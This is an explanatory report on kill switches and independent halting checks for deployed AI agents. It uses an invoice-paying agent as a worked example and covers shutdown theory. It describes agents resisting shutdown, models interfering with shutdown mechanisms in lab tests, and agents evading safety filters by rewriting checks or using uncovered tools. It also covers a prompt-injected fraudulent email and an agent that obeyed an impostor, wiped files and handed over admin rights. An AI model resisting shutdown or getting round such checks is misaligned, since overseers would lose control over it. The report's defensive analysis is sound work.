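# Kill switches and independent halting checks for deployed AI agents, and whether they hold under commercial pressure

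## What does it mean to stop an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending payments, over many steps. A factual error that would only misinform a chatbot's reader can lead an agent to delete a file or pay a stranger, possibly while nobody is watching. Regulators, security agencies and the companies that use agents therefore want a dependable way to stop one, usually called a kill switch. Whether a kill switch works depends partly on what it cuts off and whether the agent can get round it. It also depends on whether the business that holds the switch is willing to use it, since doing so often loses the business income. We need to define what counts as a stop before we can judge either.

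### An agent that pays invoices

A wholesaler might use an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example in security guidance it wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In that example, a procurement agent has broad access to a firm's financial systems, email and contracts, and an attacker uses the agent to approve payments. An agent like this has several parts, and each can keep working after another has stopped.

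The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It runs on the servers of its developer, the company that trained it. It can act only by producing tool calls, which are requests to do things such as read a message, look up a purchase order or pay an account. A second program, the harness, carries out each tool call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent for its own work or its customers, in this case the wholesaler. The tools here are the wholesaler's mailbox, its accounting database and its bank's payment service. They require credentials (passwords and digital keys), which the harness holds. The agent also has a memory, a store of notes that outlasts a single run, and it can start sub-agents, which are further agents with a narrower job, such as working through a backlog. The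 Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators do not always see the sub-agents that an agent starts.

Legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model only produces the request to send an email, and the harness, the program with access to the email account, sends it. Text in which a model resists its own shutdown likewise has no effect until a program acts on it. Revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will therefore halt an agent whatever its model produces. Perez adds the condition that the agent must not be able to alter or get round those measures itself, and many of the difficulties with kill switches come from that condition.

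### Four things that "stopped" can mean

Suppose that at ten o'clock the agent receives a fraudulent email that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. The agent changes the supplier's record, sends £18,000 to the new account, schedules two more payments for Friday and starts a sub-agent to apply the new details to the backlog. Four minutes later a clerk notices, and a colleague ends the model's run.

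The model makes no more tool calls, but the £18,000 instruction is already with the bank. Someone now has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop, as an opinion piece in Gulf News observed of a similar payment workflow. Friday's payments are in the bank's scheduler, which runs without the model. The sub-agent runs separately, so it continues. The supplier's record still holds the fraudster's account number, so the next clerk who pays that supplier by hand will pay the fraudster.

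"Stopped" can thus describe four outcomes. *No new actions* means the harness carries out no further tool calls for the agent or any sub-agent. *No running actions* means everything under way, including the backlog job and Friday's payments, has finished or been cancelled. *No remaining access* means the agent's credentials no longer work. This takes a separate step, because credentials stay valid after the run ends, and any person or program with a copy can keep using them. *Effects repaired* means the record has been corrected, the real supplier has its money, and the wholesaler has either recovered the £18,000 or accepted the loss.

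An operator can achieve any one of these without the others. If the wholesaler revokes the agent's bank key at 10:04, Friday's payments will still go out because the bank has already accepted them. Revoking the key may even make them harder to cancel, if staff can do so only through the account they have just closed. Staff can conclude little from a dashboard that shows no activity except that the agent is taking no new actions.

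Repairing the damage an agent has done is what a kill switch is least able to do. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends mechanisms that return a system to known-good behaviour, but these restore the agent without correcting the ledger. TechTarget, a trade publication for IT managers, describes rollback that reverses an agent's changes to databases and files, which would correct the supplier's record but would not recover money that had reached someone else's bank.

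### Kill switches, circuit breakers and safe states

A halting check is any mechanism outside the model that can block, pause or end an agent's actions. A kill switch is a halting check that ends the agent's activity when somebody decides to use it. A circuit breaker acts automatically when a measurement passes a set limit, such as £50,000 of payments in an hour. A pause suspends the agent so that it can later resume from the same point. The industry uses "kill switch" more loosely. TechTarget counts circuit breakers and pauses as kill switches, along with hard stops, and a vendor who advertises a kill switch may mean any of them.

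A check is fail-closed if a fault in the check itself blocks the action. If the wholesaler's payment limit runs on a server and the server crashes, a fail-closed design sends no payments until the server is back, while the opposite design lets every payment through. TechTarget similarly recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if the network connection is lost. Perez found the same idea in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, in a rule about detonators, small explosive charges that railway staff clipped to the rail as a warning. A driver who ran over one and then saw no signal had to treat the absence as a danger signal. Failing closed means that every fault in the check interrupts the business, which is one reason an operator might prefer not to build it that way.

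A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state, but Perez complains that such rules rarely specify what counts as one. For the invoice agent, a plausible safe state would require more than switching it off. It would include no half-entered payments, a list of everything still pending, locked supplier records, disabled credentials, and staff who can pay urgent bills by hand.

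### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders worked out some of this long ago. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1, 2016), the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop functions. The manufacturer Schneider Electric defines them in its help page *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. A category 0 stop is uncontrolled and immediately cuts power to the actuators (the parts that drive the motion). A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is a controlled halt with the power left on.

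Universal Robots' *Glossary* says that in a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop the arm stays on the path until it is still. The slower stop can be safer for a machine with high inertia, which can hurt people or wreck itself if it halts suddenly, according to the trade magazine Control Design. The magazine gives the example of a cold mill, which holds metal sheet under high tension. If the power is cut suddenly, the sheet stays under tension and may break, while a gradual stop releases the tension first. The magazine recommends category 0 for a fire and does not count category 2 as an emergency stop.

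A category 0 stop for the invoice agent would kill the harness and revoke every credential at the same instant. That is the right choice if the agent is emptying the bank account, but it can also interrupt a payment partway through. Paying an invoice takes at least two steps, sending the instruction to the bank and marking the invoice as paid. If the stop happens between them, the bank has paid the invoice but the ledger still shows it as open, and whoever restarts the agent or clears the queue by hand may well pay it again.

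In a category 1 stop, the harness would take no new invoices, finish or reverse the payment in progress, end the sub-agent, cancel Friday's payments, list what is still open, and only then give up its credentials. This is cleaner, but the credentials stay live until the winding down is finished, which gives the agent more time to do harm if it is itself at fault. It is probably best to cut off the model first and let ordinary software do the winding down.

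Category 2 corresponds to a pause, in which the agent stops acting but keeps its memory and credentials. A pause is suitable while someone checks one odd invoice. After a fraud, however, a single click would resume an agent that is still misled and still has access to the bank account.

Some of the surrounding rules also carry over. Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives, lists several in its documentation, including that a stop must take priority over a start and that resetting a stop must not create a hazard. The restart that pays an invoice twice would break the rule on resets.

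The comparison is limited because a machine stops moving soon after it loses power, whereas an agent relies on the model service, the harness and the credentials together, and its effects continue through systems the operator does not own. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in August 2026 guidance that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, because ending the agent's own processes may not be enough.

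### When the stop does the damage

Perez notes that even an escalator slows gradually for ordinary halts so that riders do not pitch forward, while its emergency button stops it at once and can injure them. An abrupt halt is far more dangerous at a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Stopping it suddenly can set off the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operators were trying to prevent.

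Perez's most instructive case is a train that rolled away after its locomotive was shut down. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, which left nothing to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died.

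Other systems can come to depend on an agent without anyone having planned it. Suppose accounting software pays every approved invoice on its due date unless an invoice agent has put a hold on it. If the operator switches off the agent, the holds cease but the payments continue. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, other agents similarly come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs over time. Whoever designs the stop therefore has to consider what the agent is preventing as well as what it is doing.

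### Who may stop it, and on what evidence

The red button is a poor picture of all this, in Perez's view, because a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device. He asks four questions about any stop:

- What can be interrupted, at what point, how quickly and with what collateral harm? (He calls this "technical affordances".)
- Who may interrupt it, under what conditions and against whose objection? ("Interruption authority".)
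- What evidence is enough to justify the interruption? ("Epistemic triggers".)
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it? ("Epistemic standing".)

At the wholesaler, the clerk who spots the bad payment may not have permission to stop the agent, and the engineer who does may not be able to tell a fraudulent invoice from a real one. If nobody has settled whether one suspicious payment is enough reason to stop the agent, they will discuss it while the sub-agent works through the backlog. The National Cyber Security Centre wants teams to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Letting everybody stop it is unsafe too. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger took on the owner's display name and told an agent to shut down. The agent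 obeyed without checking who he was, and it also wiped its files and handed over its administrator rights.

Perez then sorts stops into four kinds, each with a typical case. In shortened form, his answers to the four questions are these:

| Kind of stop | What can be interrupted | Who may do it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (escalator) | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain sight | Any bystander's |
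| Sequenced (process plant) | The process, in stages; an abrupt halt is dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds set in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
| Networked (railway) | A train, in coordination with the rest of the line | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers also check it | Rulebook triggers for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| Distributed (AI agent) | One part at a time, while others may run on | Developer, operator and infrastructure provider, each for its own part | Largely the firm's own judgement, which the agent may corrupt | Divided among developer, operator and user |

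Older emergency stops and alarms fail too, though seldom because the device itself is broken. At Davis station near Boston, in February 2026, a man lay caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past a marked stop button without pressing it. He died ten days later. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control room staff misread several alarms, and the gas release killed four workers. On the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage at Holland Park pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and the doors stayed shut. Seeing no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

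Perez sets agents apart because control over them is divided and because a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and act to defeat it. He notes that the laboratory experiments show such resistance is possible, not that it is common. He also acknowledges that real cases mix the four kinds. The invoice agent, with its narrow job, seems closest to the process plant, since it needs an orderly shutdown by people who understand the process. It is harder to shut down, though, because the wholesaler does not own all its parts. The developer can cut off the model, the wholesaler can stop the harness, and the bank can freeze the account, but none of them can do all three.

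## Where can a running agent be stopped?

An agent's action passes through several systems before it takes effect, and someone can interrupt it at each one. There is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). For the wholesaler's invoice agent, chips in a data centre run the model, the developer's service sends the model's output over the internet, and the harness turns that output into a tool call. The call may go through a gateway, a separate service that can refuse it. The call then reaches the bank with a credential attached, and the bank pays.

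We can try each stopping point on the fraud at 10:04, when the clerk has just noticed the £18,000 payment.

### Ending the run in the harness

The harness and the model take turns, one tool call at a time. When someone presses "cancel", the harness typically marks the run as cancelled and checks for that mark before the next turn, so the run usually stops within seconds. But if the harness is waiting for a slow reply from the bank, it may not check until the reply arrives, and someone has to kill the program itself to stop it sooner. Like any category 0 stop, killing the program can leave a payment half recorded.

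ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large organisations, has roughly this pair of controls. Advice posted on ServiceNow's site is to first choose Cancel from a menu on the workflow's card, which needs no administrator rights. If the agent stays stuck "In Progress", an administrator can find the underlying transaction on the platform and terminate it. An advantage of cancelling from the card is that the wholesaler's clerk could do it alone at 10:04.

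Cancelling a run affects very little else. The credentials keep working, and the sub-agent stops only if the harness tracks which run started which and cancels them together. The agent may also restart by itself, because an agent like this one normally runs whenever an email arrives. If another supplier writes at 10:06, a new run begins with the fraudster's account number still in the records. To prevent this, staff have to disable the trigger as well as cancel the run.

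ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that counts how often an agent's triggers fire on the same records and disables the agent once the count passes a threshold. The feature is meant to save customers from paying for useless runs. It monitors only triggers, so a single fraudulent payment would not activate it.

The harness is also the stopping point closest to the agent. An agent that can run code on the same machine as the harness may be able to interfere with it, which is the main reason to put a check somewhere else.

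### Refusing requests at a gateway

A gateway receives each request from the harness, checks whether the sender may proceed, and either forwards the request or returns an error. It can sit between the harness and the tools or between the harness and the model, and its position changes what a stop does.

MintMCP sells a gateway for tool calls that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Operational controls*, part of the company's manual, describes a single toggle in a settings area labelled "Danger zone". When an administrator turns it on, the gateway rejects every tool call routed through it for the whole organisation. Sessions already open fail at their next request. The model may keep producing calls, but each one returns an error.

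For the wholesaler, this would stop the invoice agent and the sub-agent together, as long as both send their calls through the gateway. It would also stop the agent that reorders stock and the one that answers customers. It would not stop a call that takes another route. If the harness holds the bank key and the bank accepts connections directly from the harness, calls to the bank can bypass the gateway. To prevent this, the wholesaler would have to keep the bank key inside the gateway or block every other path to the bank.

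MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that makes software for connecting business systems, puts its Agent Kill Switch on the model side. The harness sends its requests to the model through a "model proxy", and the proxy can refuse them. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the product's manual, the customer has a fair amount to do before the switch works:

1. Register each agent under a unique name and ID, and link it to its model proxies.
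2. Set up the company's identity provider (the system that issues logins) so that each agent carries a signed token with its ID and that of the person it acts for.
3. Apply a detection policy and a kill switch policy to every proxy, with the same setting in each for reading the agent's ID.

The detection policy then flags suspicious traffic, such as leaks of personal data or attempts to gain extra privileges. A person reviews the flags and may choose "Quarantine agent", after which the proxies refuse requests that carry that agent's ID. No agent goes into quarantine without a human decision, and an administrator can lift the quarantine in a few clicks.

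If the wholesaler had done all this, quarantining the invoice agent at 10:04 would have cut it off from the model, so the model would have issued it no new tool calls. The harness could still have carried out a call it had already received, and the bank key would still have worked. The proxy compares IDs character for character, so the sub-agent would have stopped too only if it shared its parent's ID.

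MuleSoft claims more for its kill switch in its marketing than in its manual. Its blog post announcing the product claims that a quarantine blocks traffic "across every Model Proxy simultaneously", and that no neighbouring agent will accept the quarantined agent's requests. According to the manual, the block applies only to proxies that have the kill switch policy, so traffic can still pass through a proxy if someone forgot to add the policy. The manual also limits the feature to gateways that customers run themselves. The blog post describes stopping a single request, a session, an agent or a whole customer account, but the manual explains only how to stop an agent. Axios reported that the switch blocks any credentials the agent needs, but the manual contains no step for revoking credentials.

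The blog post also says that a restored agent returns to exactly the state it was in before the freeze, "without manual data repair". That would be convenient after a false alarm, but after the fraud the restored agent would still be working from the fraudster's email.

CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, starts instead from the laptops and servers where customers already run its Falcon sensor software. When CrowdStrike (2026) launched Falcon Guardian, its product for policing agents, it called these devices "the control point for AI agent security". At the same September conference, CrowdStrike's Shipley told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect. CrowdStrike has since announced one.

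CrowdStrike's product cannot yet kill an agent's program on the device, although its press release promises to terminate the agent "at its root, where it runs". Further down, the same release says that the sensor stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (the endpoint being the device). DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also lists endpoint termination as planned next. CrowdStrike says that an administrator can already keep the agent from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, and can cut off its access to the company network. An agent that relaunched on a machine outside that group would presumably be free to run.

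TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products from Straiker, JetStream Security and Trust3 AI, some of which can disable one agent and leave the rest running. All of them require identifying the agent to stop. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is doing this in time. The payment the clerk is looking at by 10:04 may not carry an agent's ID.

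### Taking away the credentials

Suppose the wholesaler revokes the agent's credentials but leaves the model and the harness alone. The model keeps producing tool calls and the harness keeps sending them, but the mailbox, the accounting database and the bank reject them. This also works against a copy of the agent that nobody knew about, provided it uses the same credentials.

No single party issues all of an agent's credentials. The wholesaler's identity provider may control access to the mailbox and the accounts, but the bank issues its own key, and somebody has to revoke it with the bank. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts digital keys, standing permissions and sessions that are already logged in among the credentials an agent can use. If a stop misses one of these, the agent keeps the access it provides. Revoking a credential also locks out anyone who shares it, such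 as the finance director if the harness logs in to the bank with her account. This is one good reason for the NCSC's advice to give every agent its own identity.

Okta, a widely used identity provider, says on its support site that the "kill switch" in Okta for AI Agents is a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the linked application, then the authorization server that issues its tokens. Policy violations and odd behaviour don't trigger it automatically, although Okta says automatic triggers are on its roadmap. Customers who want a near-real-time response have to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for whoever receives them.

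Once the administrator has disabled all three, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire unless an administrator also revokes them. Such tokens commonly carry a signature and an expiry time, which the accounting system can check without contacting the issuer. This saves a query on every request, but it means that revoking a token works only if the system that receives it checks whether it has been revoked.

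### Stopping by command and stopping by lease

Every method described so far depends on a command. Someone has to decide to stop the agent, and the command has to reach every copy of it or every system that would otherwise accept its requests. The stop fails if the network is down, if a sub-agent is missing from the list, or if an administrator disables two of Okta's three records and forgets the third.

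Under a lease, the agent receives permission to act for, say, 15 minutes, and must renew it to continue. The issuer stops the agent by declining to renew. It doesn't have to send a stop command, because the bank and the accounting system check the expiry time against their own clocks. Copies that the wholesaler has lost track of also stop, unless they can obtain renewals under another identity. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials of this kind so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". The NCSC also advises giving an agent's credentials the shortest viable lifetime.

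When staff refuse to renew an agent's lease, the agent keeps running until the lease expires. If the invoice agent renewed its 15-minute lease at 10:03 and staff decide at 10:04 to refuse the next renewal, they have to wait 14 minutes, until 10:18. If the agent had renewed just before they decided, they would wait the full 15 minutes, and a sub-agent altering one supplier record a minute could alter up to 15 more records in that time. If the agent renews only at the last second and the decision comes at a random moment, the average wait is seven and a half minutes.

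In practice a harness would renew its lease early, so that one dropped connection doesn't halt the agent. If it renews a lease of *L* minutes whenever *r* minutes remain, the agent keeps its access for between *r* and *L* minutes after staff block further renewals. With a 15-minute lease renewed when 5 minutes remain, that is between 5 and 15 minutes, and 10 on average.

The same arithmetic applies if the renewal service breaks down. Every agent, healthy or not, keeps working for between *r* and *L* minutes and then stops. In this example, an outage shorter than five minutes would stop no agents, and one longer than 15 would stop all of them. The bank cannot tell a refused renewal from one that failed for technical reasons, because it sees only an expired token in either case. A lease that lets healthy agents keep working through a ten-minute outage must therefore also let a rogue agent keep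 working for at least ten minutes after its renewal is refused.

| Lease | Renewed with this much left | Longest access after refusal | Outage every healthy agent survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | Up to 1 minute |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | Up to 12 hours |

The long lease in the bottom row is useless against a fraud that takes four minutes, though an operator will be tempted by it after a broken renewal server has stopped all its agents. A sensible compromise is to use commands for speed and a fairly short lease to catch whatever they miss. The wholesaler would revoke the agent's tokens at 10:04, and any it overlooked would expire by 10:19.

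### Cutting the network

The wholesaler can cut the agent off from the bank by changing a firewall rule, disconnecting the machine that runs the harness, or shutting down a proxy that carries the agent's traffic. The agent's credentials are then of little use. An administrator can block the connection in seconds if the rule is ready, and this works even on programs that ignore a request to stop.

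However, disconnecting the machine also cuts off everything else running on it. The harness keeps running locally and may retry its last request, so the agent could resume where it left off when someone reconnects the machine. If the sub-agent runs on a different server, it keeps running. Staff will also need a separate connection to cancel Friday's payments.

The NCSC published interim advice on stopping agents in a blog post of 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had carried out unsanctioned activity. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. Turner's report for the technology news site Digit, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes the NCSC's central demand that an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on autonomous activity. Ending an agent's process may not stop its activity, so the NCSC also wants operators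 to be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the infrastructure that runs the model.

Much of the advice is about preparing for such a cut. Operators should deny network access by default and allow only the connections a task requires. Where an agent needs the internet, a proxy can block any communication outside agreed boundaries until a person approves it. A proxy can also add credentials to outgoing requests, so that the agent never holds the credentials itself. For the invoice agent, one such proxy could hold the bank key and carry all traffic to the bank, and closing it would remove the access and the connection at once.

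Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends separating, where possible, the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model. If the harness and the model share one machine, a firewall has no link between them to cut. Turner reports that the guidance ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access at the bottom to no external access and a locally hosted model at the top. An invoice agent could hardly work at the top level, because it has to receive email and pay suppliers through a bank.

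The Open Agent Safety Platform, which the chip company Nvidia launched on 28 September 2026, cuts agents off in hardware. Its first part, OpenShell, is free software that runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. A supervisor program beside each sandbox checks outgoing requests against the operator's policy. The second part, Sentry, is an optional layer that runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's data traffic. The Indian Express' *Nvidia's new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control* reports that operators can program Sentry to inspect an agent's requests and the replies, verify the agent's identity and enforce rules on which data and tools it may use.

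Nvidia claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of its crossing a boundary (*NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, Infosecurity Magazine). That would be far quicker than any procedure involving a person, but the figure is Nvidia's own and can only describe the time from detecting a breach to blocking it. If the wholesaler's policy allowed the agent to pay existing suppliers, the £18,000 payment crossed no boundary, and Sentry would not have quarantined the agent.

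Sentry also works only where it has been installed. It requires particular hardware, and the platform is a reference design that Nvidia's partners can develop into their own products. A wholesaler that rents its servers from another company would depend on that company having installed Sentry. Despite its title, Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes "a hardware-backed safety net rather than a universal 'off switch'".

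### Cutting off the model

The developer can also stop an agent by refusing the harness's requests. Each request carries a key that identifies the customer, and the developer can disable that key, suspend the customer's account or withdraw the model. The operator can usually cancel its own key too, which is the quickest way for the wholesaler to cut off the model without asking anybody. After any of these steps, each new request from the harness returns an error instead of a tool call.

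Cancelling the key at 10:04 would stop the invoice agent, the sub-agent and any other agent that shared the key. The harness would remain, with its credentials and any tool call in progress, so ordinary software would be quite well placed to wind things down. But some harnesses switch to a second supplier's model when the first stops responding. This is a sensible precaution against outages, though it would quietly undo the stop.

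In an emergency, the developer can see the requests and the model's output, but not the wholesaler's ledger or the bank's queue, and it has no obvious way of knowing that a supplier's new bank details are false. It may also be unable to stop one group of users without stopping the rest. Perez recounts how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not redeploy Fable 5 worldwide until 1 July. A business whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for more than two weeks, even though neither the business nor its agent was at fault.

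A stop at the model service affects every agent that uses the model through that service, regardless of where the harness runs or who owns it. This makes the stop powerful but hard to limit to particular agents.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer has this power only while the model runs on servers that the developer controls or can instruct. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own or rented machines without sending requests to the developer, so the developer has no account to suspend or key to cancel. The developer can take the file off its website, but copies already made will still work.

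A developer could build a check into the software that it releases with the weights, such as a daily request for permission to run, but the person running the model controls that software and can remove the check or run the weights with a different program. The developer can still sue anyone it can identify who breaks licence terms that forbid certain uses, but a lawsuit is too slow to stop a running agent.

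If the wholesaler ran its invoice agent on downloaded weights, it could no longer turn to the developer for help, but it could switch off the model's server itself. It could also still stop the agent through the harness, gateway, credentials or network, as before. This arrangement works well as long as the operator wants the agent to stop.

When the operator is a criminal, or has abandoned the agent without switching it off, the remaining controls belong to others, such as the company that rents out the servers, the internet provider and the bank. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared the idea to shutting down the whole internet. He advises companies to control the agents they run and to keep other people's agents out with ordinary defences.

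### Switching off the chips

Proposed shutdown controls built into chips appeal to people who worry about downloaded models, since even those need hardware to run. Anyone with access to a data centre can already turn off its servers, but these controls would allow a model to be stopped without relying on whoever has the chip.

One version is an off-switch, a circuit built into the chip that disables it when it receives an authentic command. The other is an operating licence, under which the chip works only while it holds a valid authorisation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such a licence in 2024, Axios reports. In a typical design, a protected part of the chip stores a key for checking signatures. The owner periodically obtains a signed licence for that chip, covering a set period or amount of computation. The chip verifies the signature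 and tracks how much time or computation remains. When the licence runs out, the chip stops working or slows drastically.

An off-switch is thus a command and an operating licence is a lease, so each has the strengths and weaknesses described earlier. The command may not reach a chip if its owner has disconnected it from the internet. A licence expires even on a disconnected chip, but a breakdown at the licensing authority could halt law-abiding data centres. Somebody who stole the authority's signing keys could grant licences to anyone or, in the off-switch version, disable chips across a whole country.

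Neither version is close to being used to stop agents. Versions of the underlying technology exist, but CNAS itself says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. An attacker with physical access to the chip has far more opportunity to do this than one who can only send it messages. CNAS also says that the countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate so that every such chip had the mechanism. Chips sold without it would keep working until they wore out, and the scheme would not cover the ordinary computers that can run smaller models.

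The chips are the wrong place to stop the invoice agent. The developer spreads its customers' requests over many chips, and each chip may serve many customers at once. Nobody at the wholesaler could find out which chips were running the agent at 10:04. Switching them off would also interrupt other customers' work, and the developer's service would send the agent's next request to another machine. A chip-level stop makes sense only in an emergency large enough to justify shutting down a data centre, or when an owner refuses every other request to stop the agent.

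### The stopping points compared

The table shows what each stopping point would do for the wholesaler if it were used at 10:04. None of them would cancel Friday's payments or correct the supplier's record.

| Stopping point | Who controls it | How fast | What it leaves running | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run in the harness | Operator, or the firm that hosts the harness | Seconds, or longer if a tool call hangs | Separate sub-agents, triggers for new runs, all credentials | Very little |
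| Gateway | Operator's administrators | At the next request | Calls already forwarded, and any that take another route | One agent ID (MuleSoft) or every agent in the organisation (MintMCP) |
| Credentials, by command | Whoever issued each one, including the bank | At the next request if the tool checks with the issuer, otherwise at expiry | The model, the harness and any credential that staff overlook | Every person or program that shares the credential |
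| Credentials, by lease | Whoever renews them | Up to 15 minutes with a 15-minute lease | Everything until expiry, then the model and the harness | Nothing, unless the renewal service fails and stops every agent |
| Network | Operator, or the firm that rents out the servers | Seconds with a rule prepared in advance; milliseconds after detection, by Nvidia's claim for Sentry | Programs on the disconnected machine, and sub-agents elsewhere | Other work on the same machine or connection |
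| Model service | Developer; operator for its own key | At the next request | The tool call in progress, all credentials, any substitute model | Every agent on the key, or every user of the model |
| Chips | Data centre owner today; a licensing authority under the proposals | Unproven; a licence would have to run out first | Copies on other chips | Every customer's work on those chips |

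## How can a check be kept out of the agent's reach?

None of these stopping points is much use if the agent can undo it, which is why Perez wants them beyond the agent's control. An instruction is the weakest check by that standard. The wholesaler could start the model's input with an instruction never to pay a new account until a member of staff has confirmed the details. But the fraudster's email is also part of that input, and the model's next tool call depends on both. If the email leads the model to ignore the rule, or the model misapplies it, the harness will send the payment because nothing in the harness enforces the rule. A barrier works regardless of what the model has read or produced. If the bank requires a second signature for every payment to a new account, a payment without one fails.

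A check written as software can be almost as weak if it runs inside the agent's own program. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) write that an agent that can run code may be able to replace a safety filter while the program is running, rewrite the function that does the checking, or get around the filter by using a tool it doesn't cover. Dobrin and Chmiel, who work at the AI company ARYA Labs, think that patching these holes one by one doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is that the filter is in the wrong place.

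### Why an agent might resist a stop

An agent could get round a check by mistake, or because an attacker has misled it. Theorists have worried for longer about a more general cause, which is that continuing to run helps with almost any goal. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions, because it couldn't play chess while off.

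The philosopher Thornley (2024) made the argument precise in *The shutdown problem*. His agent has a shutdown button and can leave it alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These options differ only in how likely they make a press. Thornley proves, under conditions that mostly look harmless, that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. ("Prefers" means only that the agent behaves as if it had the preference.) His second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. His third shows that a patient agent will accept a worse outcome now to influence the button later, and that the more patient it is, the greater the sacrifice it will accept.

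Suppose an agent scores a point for each invoice it pays, and expects 100 points if it runs all day but 40 if someone presses the button at noon. With a 50 per cent chance of a press, it expects 70 points. If it could cut that chance to 10 per cent, it would expect 94. An agent that maximised its score would therefore be willing to leave almost 24 invoices unpaid to interfere with the button. Thornley's theorems also cover agents that don't maximise a score.

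Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we can learn much from such results about a real emergency. An agent may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the advantage of staying on. Thornley's agent also hasn't been asked to stop. A request is evidence that something has gone wrong, so it should change what the agent expects from carrying on. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. The reply seems fair, but it requires an agent that believes the request and gives it weight, and an operator can't easily confirm either beforehand. Some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism in laboratory tests, though Thorstad points out that no significant harm was at stake in the most comprehensive study and that clearer instructions could remove the behaviour.

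### Training an agent not to mind

Developers could instead try to train agents to be indifferent to being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives an example of how ordinary training can go wrong. A robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it gets nothing. The average reward for carrying boxes falls to about 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors because of interruptions that nobody intended to be part of the task.

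Whether this happens depends on the training method. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate of an action's value as if the best available action will come next, even when a person forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions leave no lasting bias in an agent trained this way. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, so interruptions affect what the agent learns, but a simple change to the method fixes this.

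That is more encouraging than Thornley's theorems, with two reservations. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action often enough, so the button must sometimes fail during training, though less and less often. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether their result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models with rewards.

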